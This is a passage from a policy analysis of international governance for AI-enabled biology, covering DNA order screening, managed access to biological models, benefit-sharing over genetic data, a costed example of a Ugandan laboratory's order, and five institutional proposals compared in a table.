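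Donors also influence how these tools develop. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit funder that has just hired Tessa Alexanian, who helped build the Common Mechanism. By 2030 it wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants DNA to stay cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers, which few of the other proposals make an explicit target. The group concedes that checking gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, because there are new ways to assemble genomes from short fragments.

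Sentinel Bio also wants to keep bad actors uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through, a goal that is harder to reconcile with the needs of small laboratories. Under the American policy, an honest customer needs a clear way to find out which suppliers NIST's standards cover, and the Indian proposal would let any buyer check a supplier's accreditation instantly. But a criminal could use a public list of careful suppliers to learn where not to order. The conflict would mostly disappear if nearly every supplier screened orders, so it is mainly a problem for the next few years.

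### Who may use a model

Managed access moves the check earlier, before anyone has designed a sequence. NTI's *Reducing AIxBio Risks* describes a framework of risk levels, access tiers, and practices for verifying that users are legitimate. NTI wants developers and biologists to work out best practices for each. In a simple version, anyone could download a low-risk model that predicts protein shapes, while users of a riskier model would have to register under their own names. The most dangerous models would stay on the developer's computers, where vetted users could send requests and the developer could log them.

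Vetting means establishing who the applicant is, whether a real institution employs them and whether the project makes sense. The obvious evidence is a university email address, a list of publications and a letter from a biosafety committee. Google DeepMind runs a light version of this for AlphaFold 3, its model of how proteins and other molecules fit together. Researchers use a form to request the model's parameters for non-commercial use only, and the company decides each request, usually aiming to reply within two or three working days. The restriction protects the company's business at least as much as safety, but the process shows that a developer can handle applications quickly.

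Few other biological models have anything similar. In early 2025, only 3% of the about 375 models examined by the research group Epoch AI had any safeguard, even counting measures as modest as leaving some viruses out of the training data. Cost is probably part of the reason. A university group that posts a model for free has no staff to check users' identities, and if it keeps the model on its own servers instead, it must also pay for the computing.

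Applicants bear the rest of the burden, which is heavier for some than for others. A professor at Stanford can produce the evidence in an afternoon, but an equally trustworthy researcher at a new university in a poor country may have few publications and no biosafety committee. An applicant's country can matter even more than paperwork. Since April 2025, the US National Institutes of Health has barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its restricted databases of human genetic and health data, regardless of a project's merits. Applying the same rule to a biological AI model would raise the old argument about refused exports in a new form.

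Restricting access to a model gives little protection if an equally good one is free to download. A malicious user can take the unrestricted model, so the restrictions mostly burden honest users. Most of the potentially dangerous tools in the survey that Chan and colleagues cite were fully open source. Managed access therefore makes most sense for a new model that is clearly more capable than any open one, and the case for it weakens as open models catch up. At a UNIDIR event, Geoffrey Otim proposed a common framework for biological design tools that would include tiers of access and help countries in the Global South get the safeguarded versions. UNIDIR records this as one panelist's recommendation, and no government has to act on it.

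### Who owns a sequence

Biological models are trained on data from samples, often collected in the tropics, where most species live. The Convention on Biological Diversity recognises each state's sovereign rights over its genetic resources. Under the Convention's 2010 Nagoya Protocol, a company that wants a plant or microbe from a country that regulates access must get permission and agree on how to share the benefits. Genetic sequences in public databases largely fall outside this system, because a company can download them without contacting the countries the samples came from.

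AI makes it harder for countries to trace what they lose when others use their genetic resources. When a company makes a drug from one plant, the plant's home country can at least identify the source. But the AI model Evo 2 was trained on trillions of letters of DNA, and a protein it designs may not closely resemble anything in that data. No country could show that the design depended on DNA from its microbes. Supplying countries therefore want a share of what the models produce in general, rather than of particular products.

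In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia feared it could not afford. The dispute led to a 2011 agreement under which companies that use the WHO's influenza network contribute money and promise some of their pandemic vaccines or other products. Countries can also be penalized directly for sharing. When scientists in southern Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many countries banned flights from the region within days.

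Thomas puts the complaint most strongly in *AI's Large Looting Models?*, written for the ETC Group, which campaigns against corporate control of biotechnology. He argues that AI has set off a new rush for genetic data and calls the field the next frontier of biopiracy, the taking of biological resources without fair consent or payment. He says companies turn biodiversity into private digital assets while communities lose control and income. He cites a 2024 market survey that found 97 companies using generative AI in biology. Together they had raised more than $1 billion a year since 2021, and three-quarters were working on drug discovery.

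Those figures show that investors expect profits, not that there are any to share yet. "Piracy" is also an awkward word for downloading data whose owners posted it for anyone to use, and Thomas notes that AlphaFold was trained on public protein data. His argument about consent is stronger: a community that let a botanist take a leaf in 1995 did not agree to have the leaf's DNA used to train a commercial model, and nobody asked again. Basecamp Research, a company whose representative Thomas interviewed, collects samples under agreements that promise royalties to the places they came from, so a developer evidently can track where its data came from if it plans to from the start.

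### The fund and the annex

The biodiversity convention avoids the tracing problem by basing a company's payments on its size and sector, regardless of whose sequences it used. The decision that created the Cali Fund covers sectors that benefit from genetic data, such as drugs, cosmetics and biotechnology. A company in one of these sectors should pay if it exceeds two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The suggested rate is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue, and at least half of the money should go to indigenous peoples and local communities.

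A company with revenue of $500 million and a profit of $40 million would therefore owe $400,000 based on profit or $500,000 based on revenue. A start-up with $100 million from investors but no sales or profit would owe nothing, and much of AI biology consists of such firms. The larger weakness is that the decision uses the word "should" and does not bind companies, so governments have to pass their own laws if they want to compel payment. The fund is still nearly empty, so supplying countries have gained an accepted principle but almost no money.

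The WHO's version is an annex to the Pandemic Agreement, which its members adopted in May 2025. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers are to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests in a pandemic emergency, at least half of that as a donation. The annex has to settle the details, including who must share pathogen samples and sequences and what companies sign in return. Members had aimed to finish it by May 2026, but they were still working on it when the negotiating group's ninth meeting opened. States cannot sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly adopts the annex. The eventual deal will be less valuable because the United States has left the WHO, and many of the companies that would use the data are American.

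### The case for leaving data open

Scientists who favour open data fear that benefit-sharing rules would slow the work that produces the benefits. In January 2020, vaccine makers began designing coronavirus vaccines within days of the genome's publication, before most of them had a sample. Negotiating permission first could have delayed them by weeks. Free databases matter most to people who cannot afford to build their own. A laboratory in Malawi can look up the predicted shape of nearly any known protein at no charge, because earlier researchers made their data public and Google DeepMind published the predictions.

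Restricting data could also hurt the supplying countries, because a government that withholds its sequences makes its own diseases less visible to the models.

These arguments are strong against charging for each download or making every user negotiate, but much weaker against the Cali approach, under which the databases stay open and only large companies are asked to pay. Free access is also less useful to a scientist who lacks the computers to use the data.

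Registration is harder to agree on. Many developing countries want people who download pathogen sequences under the WHO system to identify themselves, so that companies cannot use the data and then deny it. Defenders of open science dislike this because some databases have always allowed anonymous use. Biosecurity specialists also want to know who downloads the most dangerous data, though for different reasons. One login could serve both purposes, so the African Group and American biosecurity experts share an interest that neither has emphasized.

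### One laboratory's order

Suppose a four-person laboratory at a public university in Uganda wants to develop a cheaper blood test for Rift Valley fever, which kills livestock and sometimes people. It needs a restricted AI model to design a stable version of one viral protein, then a 1,500-letter piece of DNA to make the protein. An American university funds the work from a federal grant. The new policy covers organizations that receive grant money through another recipient, so the laboratory would probably have to use a certified DNA supplier, although Gronvall's reading of the policy's scope leaves some doubt.

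All times and prices in the table are assumptions, because vetting programmes and suppliers rarely publish these figures. The duties come from a named source only where the last column lists one.

| Step | What the laboratory provides | Time (assumed) | Cost (assumed) | Source for the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply for the model | Identity, employer, project plan, biosafety letter | 3 weeks | None | NTI for the legitimacy check; documents assumed |
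| Run the model | An account with a cloud company | 1 week | $300 | Assumed |
| Order the DNA | The sequence and a note on how AI produced it | Same day | $150 | NTI for the certified supplier and the proposed note |
| Answer questions about the order | Intended use and details of the institution | 2 weeks | $120 | Gammack |
| Receive the DNA | Import permit | 3 weeks | $100 | DNA Script for long deliveries; permit assumed |

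The process takes nine weeks and costs $670. Safeguards account for five of those weeks and, if the supplier passes the cost on, $120 for two hours of a reviewer's time. If the developer answered as fast as Google DeepMind aims to for AlphaFold 3, safeguards would add about two and a half weeks instead. Delivery would still take three weeks without screening. DNA Script, which sells benchtop synthesizers and so has a commercial interest in the claim, says that researchers far from the main production centres in Europe and the United States face long delivery times.

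The review fee adds 80% to the price of a $150 DNA order but only 0.8% to a $15,000 order, so a fixed cost per flagged order falls hardest on laboratories that buy little at a time. Obtaining the documents may be harder than paying the fee. The African rules that Masisi and colleagues reviewed do not require scientists to disclose AI's role, so the Ugandan biosafety committee may have no procedure for writing the letter that a developer wants. If the laboratory bought from an uncertified supplier to save time, its university could lose American funding.

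In return, the laboratory and everyone else in Uganda get some protection from an engineered outbreak. Nobody knows how much screening reduces the danger, but invented numbers can illustrate the balance. If a pandemic would cost the country $2.5 billion, and worldwide screening lowered the yearly chance of one by 1 in 10,000, the protection would be worth $250,000 a year to Uganda, enough to pay for about 2,000 reviews like this one. The country could easily gain overall while the laboratory loses money, because the laboratory pays for its own review and receives only a tiny part of the benefit. It would also have nearly the same protection if it alone avoided the checks. This is a reason for governments or donors to pay for reviews of small orders, instead of charging the laboratories that study dangerous viruses.

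### Computing as assistance

In the same UNIDIR document, Cassidy Nelson proposed one form of compensation through the Biological Weapons Convention. By equipment under Article X, states usually mean physical things such as pipettes and sequencing machines. Nelson recommended that the convention's planned cooperation mechanism explicitly recognise cloud computing and credits for secure online access to models as material assistance. She argues that the lack of specialised chips is a major barrier to equity, and that remote access avoids the risks of shipping hardware or publishing a sensitive model.

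For the Ugandan laboratory, such credits would cover the largest single expense, the $300 for computing. They would not shorten the weeks of waiting, lower the price of the DNA or fix an unreliable internet connection. They also leave the donor in control, because credits run out and the donor can cancel an account immediately, whereas a centrifuge keeps working after relations between two governments worsen. Developing countries might reasonably worry that rich ones would count cheap credits at full price and then send less equipment.

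A cautious donor might plausibly offer credits for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because its use is easier to monitor there than in someone else's laboratory. Countries that have asked for technology under Article X for decades may accept that condition if the credits come with guaranteed terms, such as a fixed period and a right to appeal against cancellation. The recipient laboratory would benefit more if the identity check for its computing account also satisfied the DNA supplier, since it would then have to prove who it was only once.

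## Whether one body should own the issue, and the other proposals

The Ugandan laboratory would have to deal with a model developer, a DNA supplier and an American funder, each with its own rules, and it could not take a dispute to any international office. Supporters of a single owner point to the same problem on a larger scale. When several bodies each hold part of an issue, some of it gets no attention, their rules can conflict, and after a failure each can say that another was responsible. A single body with a mandate over all of AI in biology would supposedly fix these problems.

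### Testing the case for a single owner

The claim about gaps is the best supported, because no international body deals with the release and adaptation of biological AI models. But the number of bodies did not cause that gap, and giving one body the mandate would not necessarily close it. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has had a clear mandate over biological weapons for half a century, but its members have never agreed on a way to check compliance.

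The World Health Organization's unfinished annex on sharing pathogens and their genetic data could legally require a health ministry to share a sequence that a security ministry wants to restrict. Some scientists also want certain data withheld. In April 2026 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of senior Chinese and Western researchers, urged governments to help secure the most worrying pathogen datasets against malicious use in training AI models. The full statement appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

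The conflict is only a possibility so far, because members have not agreed on the annex. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* reports that negotiators plan three more rounds of talks before the World Health Assembly meets in May 2027. The final text might let databases check who their users are, which would remove much of the conflict. A single body would still face such conflicts, as the BWC's long dispute over export refusals shows, but it could settle them in one place, which would help governments that have few officials to send to meetings.

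No international body is accountable for AI in biology in the way the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is for chemical weapons. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* lists what OPCW members were to do at their five-day yearly conference in November 2026: consider changes to the 2027 programme and budget, elect 21 members of the executive council and review a report on how states had carried out the treaty in 2025. Members who think the organisation has failed therefore know whom to question and when.

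A body that is held responsible for a problem can also lose members over it. The United States gave the WHO's handling of Covid-19 as a reason for leaving, although the WHO had no power to send investigators into China without China's consent. A new body for AI in biology with equally weak powers would probably be blamed for outbreaks it could not have prevented. It might even make matters worse if governments referred every hard question to it and then treated the question as dealt with. The case for a single responsible body therefore depends on states giving it real authority, and their record on biological weapons gives little reason to expect that they would.

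### The case for several overlapping bodies

Political scientists call a set of overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them a regime complex. Kal Raustiala and David Victor coined the term in a 2004 article, *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, about seeds and other plant material used in breeding and research. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the Convention on Biological Diversity, the world trade rules on patents and a treaty on plant breeders' rights all covered this material. Raustiala and Victor found that states take a question to whichever forum suits them. Negotiators often leave the resulting contradictions in the texts for governments to resolve when they apply the rules at home. This reads more like a warning than a recommendation. The present dispute over who owns a genetic sequence grew out of the same institutions.

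Robert Keohane and Victor were more favourable in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). They argued that when states' interests differ widely and nobody is sure which policies will work, a loose set of institutions can adapt better than one comprehensive treaty. Willing states can go ahead without waiting for the others, and a failure in one forum does not stop work in the rest. Keohane and Victor proposed judging whether such a set is adequate by its coherence, accountability, clarity of rules, durability, fit with scientific knowledge and fairness.

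The bodies that deal with parts of AI and biology are fairly durable as a group. The United States left the WHO but stayed in the biological and chemical weapons treaties. If one organisation had handled everything, leaving it would have taken the United States out of everything. The group also benefits from varied expertise, since the AI institutes understand models and the OPCW understands toxins. It does badly on clarity and accountability. A university that wants to release a genome model can find no international rule on whether it may, and no international official has to explain why there isn't one. The group's record on fairness is mixed, because nearly every country belongs to the BWC but few belong to the network of AI institutes.

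Overlap is useful when one body can catch what another misses, as might happen during an outbreak. It cannot help with the release of a biological model, because no international body covers that. Keohane and Victor's argument is therefore a good reason to keep the existing bodies separate, but not to leave model releases uncovered. States could make a body responsible for these releases without merging the others, and the main proposals differ in how close they come to doing so.

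### A stronger Biological Weapons Convention

Reform of the BWC is the most advanced proposal. The working group's draft report would create one mechanism for scientific advice, another for international cooperation, and a new group to continue discussing compliance and verification.

The scientific mechanism has two parts because its designers want both broad participation and readable reports. The Review Group is open to experts from every member state, and the smaller Reporting Committee writes the reports. If the Review Group took up AI-designed proteins, for instance, a temporary group of modellers and virologists might examine them and the committee might write up the results. The Review Group would report to the member states each year, and the five-yearly review conference would receive a compilation. Governments would then decide whether to act on the findings.

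One lesson from the UN Secretary-General's scientific board, UNIDIR reports, is that scientific advice has an effect only when somebody translates it for diplomats, for example in short papers and informal briefings. Conflicts of interest are another difficulty. CBW Events describes delegates asking in August what would happen if an expert failed to declare one, and whether the government that nominated the expert would be at fault, but they left both questions open. Richard Guthrie, who writes those accounts and has served on advisory committees, thinks the threat to an expert's reputation is a serious deterrent. Experts on AI will have such conflicts more often than experts on most subjects, since many of the people who know the models best work for the companies that make them.

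The cooperation mechanism would also have a small Steering Group to oversee it and a larger Advisory Group to discuss needs and offers of help. Because the two mechanisms belong to one package, a dispute over either can block both.

On 18 August 2026, the second day of that month's session, the chair announced that delegations had agreed on 90.6% of the draft text. This figure counted only wording that delegations had accepted in a formal meeting, which is marked green in the draft. Wording accepted only in informal consultations is marked yellow, and by the end of August the treaty's staff put green and yellow together at 93.5%. Neither figure measures difficulty, because a long uncontroversial paragraph counts for more than a short one that several governments will not accept. The chair had set aside some of the hardest subjects, including when decisions need consensus and what powers the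 yearly meeting of members should have.

Even the green text could lapse, because delegations accepted it *ad referendum*, which in these talks means that they agreed to each part on the assumption that they would later agree to the whole. If they reject the whole, no government has to stand by its agreement to any part. Yellow text is weaker still. On the first day of the August session, somebody objected to turning the first yellow paragraph green, and other objections followed. The chair, Frederico Meyer, asked several delegations why they had accepted wording in the consultations that they now refused in the formal meeting.

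Iran, Russia and the United States have raised most of the visible objections, for different reasons. Iranian and Russian ministers met a week before the August session and announced their countries would cooperate more fully in several forums, including the BWC. Russia wants the group to consider its proposal for reports on military laboratories abroad. Iran submitted a paper on banning attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities. The United States has resisted language on legally binding measures, money from outside donors and regional balance among the scientific advisers.

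A dispute in August over one sentence shows how slow this can be. The sentence concerned the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists that the InterAcademy Partnership has endorsed. The United States proposed deleting it. Iran wanted the group to "take note" of the guidelines instead of "acknowledging" them, and China, which had earlier wanted "endorse", refused to accept anything weaker than "acknowledge". None of these verbs would have made the guidelines binding. The countries could still compromise on other subjects. On the last day, Iran and the United States both asked for more time to consider a text on the yearly reports, and by the afternoon everyone had accepted it.

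None of the reported objections is to scientific advice about AI as such, so if the package fails, it will probably be because of something else in it. The working group's last session is due on 7–11 December 2026. The members' yearly meeting follows on 14–16 December and is supposed to set the dates of the 2027 review conference, which would have to adopt the package. Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the conference that created the group, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". He has a stake in the talks' success, but Guthrie also doubts that many members would pay for another four years of talks after a failure.

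Even success would give the BWC no say over peaceful biological models.

### A new inspection agency

An agency with its own inspectors would come closest to what most people mean by an owner. The OPCW shows what such an agency can do, but creating it took a very long time by the standards of AI. Its founding treaty took effect in 1997, thirteen years after the United States proposed intrusive chemical inspections.

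The agency would also need something to inspect. Laboratories and AI models are hard to check, so DNA suppliers are better suited to inspection. They have premises, staff and, in countries that require screening, records of it. An inspector could place test orders and see whether anybody stopped them. An agency limited to suppliers would be responsible for only one step of the chain, but it could check that step without judging anyone's intentions.

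Groups that are very worried about AI in biology have generally asked for less than an agency. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) came out of an unofficial dialogue between Americans, Chinese and people from other countries. INHR, a non-governmental group in Geneva, organised the dialogue with an American think tank. Four of the twenty recommendations are about international cooperation. One of these asks governments to investigate possible international agreements and institutions, but does not propose one. The scientists in London wanted graded oversight modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories, with early access for the relevant authorities to test potentially dangerous systems. They wanted the leading AI countries to build the capacity for such tests at home.

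### The call from Bridgetown

At a summit on AI safety held by the UN and Barbados in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a new international framework. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes him calling on states to develop it "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight". dpa-AFX reports that he told journalists at the close of the summit that he wanted states to "begin discussions" on a framework. Governments could begin discussions within the year and still take years longer to develop the framework.

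The framework would include coordinated testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of the most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* adds that countries would report serious incidents across borders. Guterres asked for comparable assessments and common terms, not identical national rules, so that a test result from one country would mean something in another (WAM, 2026). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had told Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation on AI*, that the framework would not be uniform global regulation. He also said it is not meant to be a treaty, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

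This proposal is attractive for biology because it would deal with AI models before anybody misuses them, and could do so in every country. Of the five proposals, it could most easily cover the release of a model for peaceful purposes. But its elements are general, so somebody would have to add provisions on biology. Independent evaluation is also meant for the most advanced models, usually the largest general-purpose ones, so a university's genome model could go unevaluated. Gill offered some grounds for a wider scope when he argued that risks arise wherever people use AI without adequate safeguards, not only in a few leading laboratories. The summit left out military AI, so state weapons programmes would remain a matter for the BWC.

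The proposal has more support from small countries than from the United States and China, which matter most for its success. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 had never taken part in discussions on the subject. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained that small states often have no influence over rules that affect them. She wanted AI companies to be liable if one of their agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and her government to be able to shut off a model it had bought. The United States was expected to send a senior diplomat and China some experts, but Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a commitment from either.

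Funding is another weakness. Guterres has proposed a fund, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, to help countries test AI in local conditions, but the hosts' closing statement named no donors. Low-income countries need such help. HeadTopics cites a World Bank report that counted 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. These teams handle computer failures and attacks, not outbreaks, but a country with nobody to investigate an AI incident could do little to meet a duty to report one.

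Governments would have to provide enforcement, and France has suggested one way to do it. President Emmanuel Macron told the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a separate Paris Call for AI Security, and that companies should have to accept its principles before they can sell in a country's market. The European Union is large enough to make such a condition effective, but if Barbados set it, a company could stop selling there. A group of small countries that set the same condition might have some influence. A condition on sales would not affect a university that sells nothing and posts its model for free.

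The timetable is tight. Gill listed a second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, an AI summit in Switzerland in June and a meeting of the G20 group of large economies in Manchester in December. The year Guterres allowed will have run out by the December meeting. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will decide how hard to press.

### Agreements among a few powers

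Lewis recommends nearly the opposite of Bridgetown. He argues that an international agreement on AI requires governments to see the same threat, agree that it needs a response, and keep the number of participants small enough to reach a deal. His model is nuclear arms control, where memories of the Second World War and the Cuban missile crisis gave American and Soviet leaders a common fear. In his view, Russia's thinking on AI is unclear, and China seems to believe it can manage the risk without pausing development.

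Lewis thinks any AI agreement without China would have limited value, but he warns that China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. He writes that in conventional arms talks, China was careful to propose limits that covered American weapons but not its own. This weakens his case for small groups, because talks between two parties with opposite aims can fail as completely as talks among 189. If a headline carried by HeadTopics is accurate, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia recently signed a symbolic peace declaration in Shenzhen without any deal on arms control.

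The more specific objection concerns open models. A nuclear agreement between two countries could cover most of the world's warheads because very few other countries had any, but AI-enabled biological tools come from dozens of countries, and anyone can copy the open ones. An agreement between the United States and China could still accomplish a good deal, since many of the strongest models come from their companies and universities, but it would not bind a laboratory in a third country or recover a file already online. A Pacific Forum analysis treats open-source biological models as a reason for the two countries to cooperate with each other and with other partners.

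Legitimacy also matters for practical reasons. Governments would have to enforce the rules on their own laboratories and DNA buyers, and those that had no part in writing them might not bother. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, states that AI governance must be globally inclusive and aligned with existing treaties, including the BWC. But inclusion can slow agreement. The BWC's working group still has no final text after more than fifty days of formal talks.

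The scientists at the London dialogue took a position between the two. They gave the leading AI countries, "the US and China in particular", a special responsibility for coordination, but did not propose that those two decide for everyone. They also wanted governments to help build defences in regions whose weak biosecurity makes others vulnerable. For AI-enabled cyberattacks, which they considered more urgent, they wanted governments and developers to set thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, and to write them into "a legal compact". They did not ask for this in biology, where their firmest demand was for governments to coordinate on compulsory screening of DNA orders. For open models, they suggested filtering dangerous biology out of the training data, but admitted that this would only slow the spread of dangerous abilities.

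Official talks between the United States and China have produced little public output on biology. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, which Berliner Zeitung calls a hotline, but neither appears to have announced a commitment on biological models.

Unofficial talks have gone further. A joint statement published by NTI (2026) came from its dialogue with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. The participants reaffirmed their shared view that nobody should ever create mirror life, and called for national and international frameworks against it. Mirror life means organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural living things, and some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise them. NTI also describes concern about misuse by non-state actors, which neither government has any reason to defend.

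Mirror life is comparatively easy to agree on because nobody has made it, so neither country would have to give anything up. A limit on open biological models would be harder, because researchers and companies in both countries already release such models. A vice-president of a non-profit and the head of an association signed the joint statement, and they could not bind their governments. Still, their agreement suggests that a small group might begin with a few things that nobody should build and leave regulating models generally until later.

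### Shared standards without new authority

Technical standards are the only one of the five options that people can use now. The tools UNIDIR describes, such as those for screening DNA orders and grading biological models, don't need a treaty. Speakers at its August event said the tools could help countries carry out the BWC at home and inform later work on verification. INHR suggests testing models together with the robots and other tools they operate, since a harmless component can become dangerous as part of a larger system. It also suggests using safe substitutes for risky experiments, so that nobody makes a dangerous organism to prove that a model could design it.

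These standards can improve quickly because engineers can revise software without approval from 189 governments. But careless or malicious developers can ignore them until a government or a large customer requires them, as American research funders are doing for DNA orders. Such requirements give the countries with the most money and the largest markets the most control over which standard becomes normal. Even a voluntary standard can become a diplomatic problem when somebody tries to put it into a treaty document, as the argument over the Tianjin guidelines showed.

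### How the five compare

| Proposal | Mandate | Enforcement | Participation | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger BWC | Biological weapons, with scientific advice that could cover AI | Advice only; talks on verification continue | Nearly universal membership, uneven attendance | Possible from 2027 if all members agree |
| New inspection agency | Whatever its founding treaty covers | Potentially the strongest | Uncertain; major powers might stay out | Probably a decade or more |
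| UN framework for AI risk | Civilian AI in general; biology not yet specified | Left to governments, perhaps through market access | Open to all, but no commitment from the US or China | A text in 2027 at the earliest |
| Agreement among a few powers | Whatever they choose to cover | Each power against its own companies | Excludes most developing economies | Quick if they agree, but no sign of a deal on biology |
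| Shared technical standards | One step of the chain at a time | None until a government or buyer requires them | Open to anyone with the staff to use them | Already in use |

An inspection agency would have the strongest enforcement but is the least likely to exist in time. Standards are the quickest option but the weakest against anyone who ignores them. The UN framework has the most suitable scope for the missing step, the release and adaptation of biological models, provided it covers smaller specialised models as well as the largest ones.

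States could combine these proposals. The BWC's scientists could identify which biological abilities deserve concern, and the UN framework could turn that advice into common tests and a definition of a reportable incident. The United States and China could then apply the tests to their own developers first, since they have the most to test. If the work were divided this way, one body's failure would do less damage than the failure of a single agency, but somebody would still need to notice problems that neither of two bodies handles. The UN's scientific panel on AI could point these out in its yearly reports without any new powers, but it could not oblige anyone to respond.

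As a smaller step, INHR also recommends that each government name one institution as its official technical contact on AI and biology, which would help under any of these arrangements. In the four-country case, officials in the country with the outbreak would then at least know whom to call in the countries that supplied the model and the DNA. Many African governments divide the subject among three ministries, so choosing the contact could take some negotiation among them, and the official who gets the job will need time and a budget.
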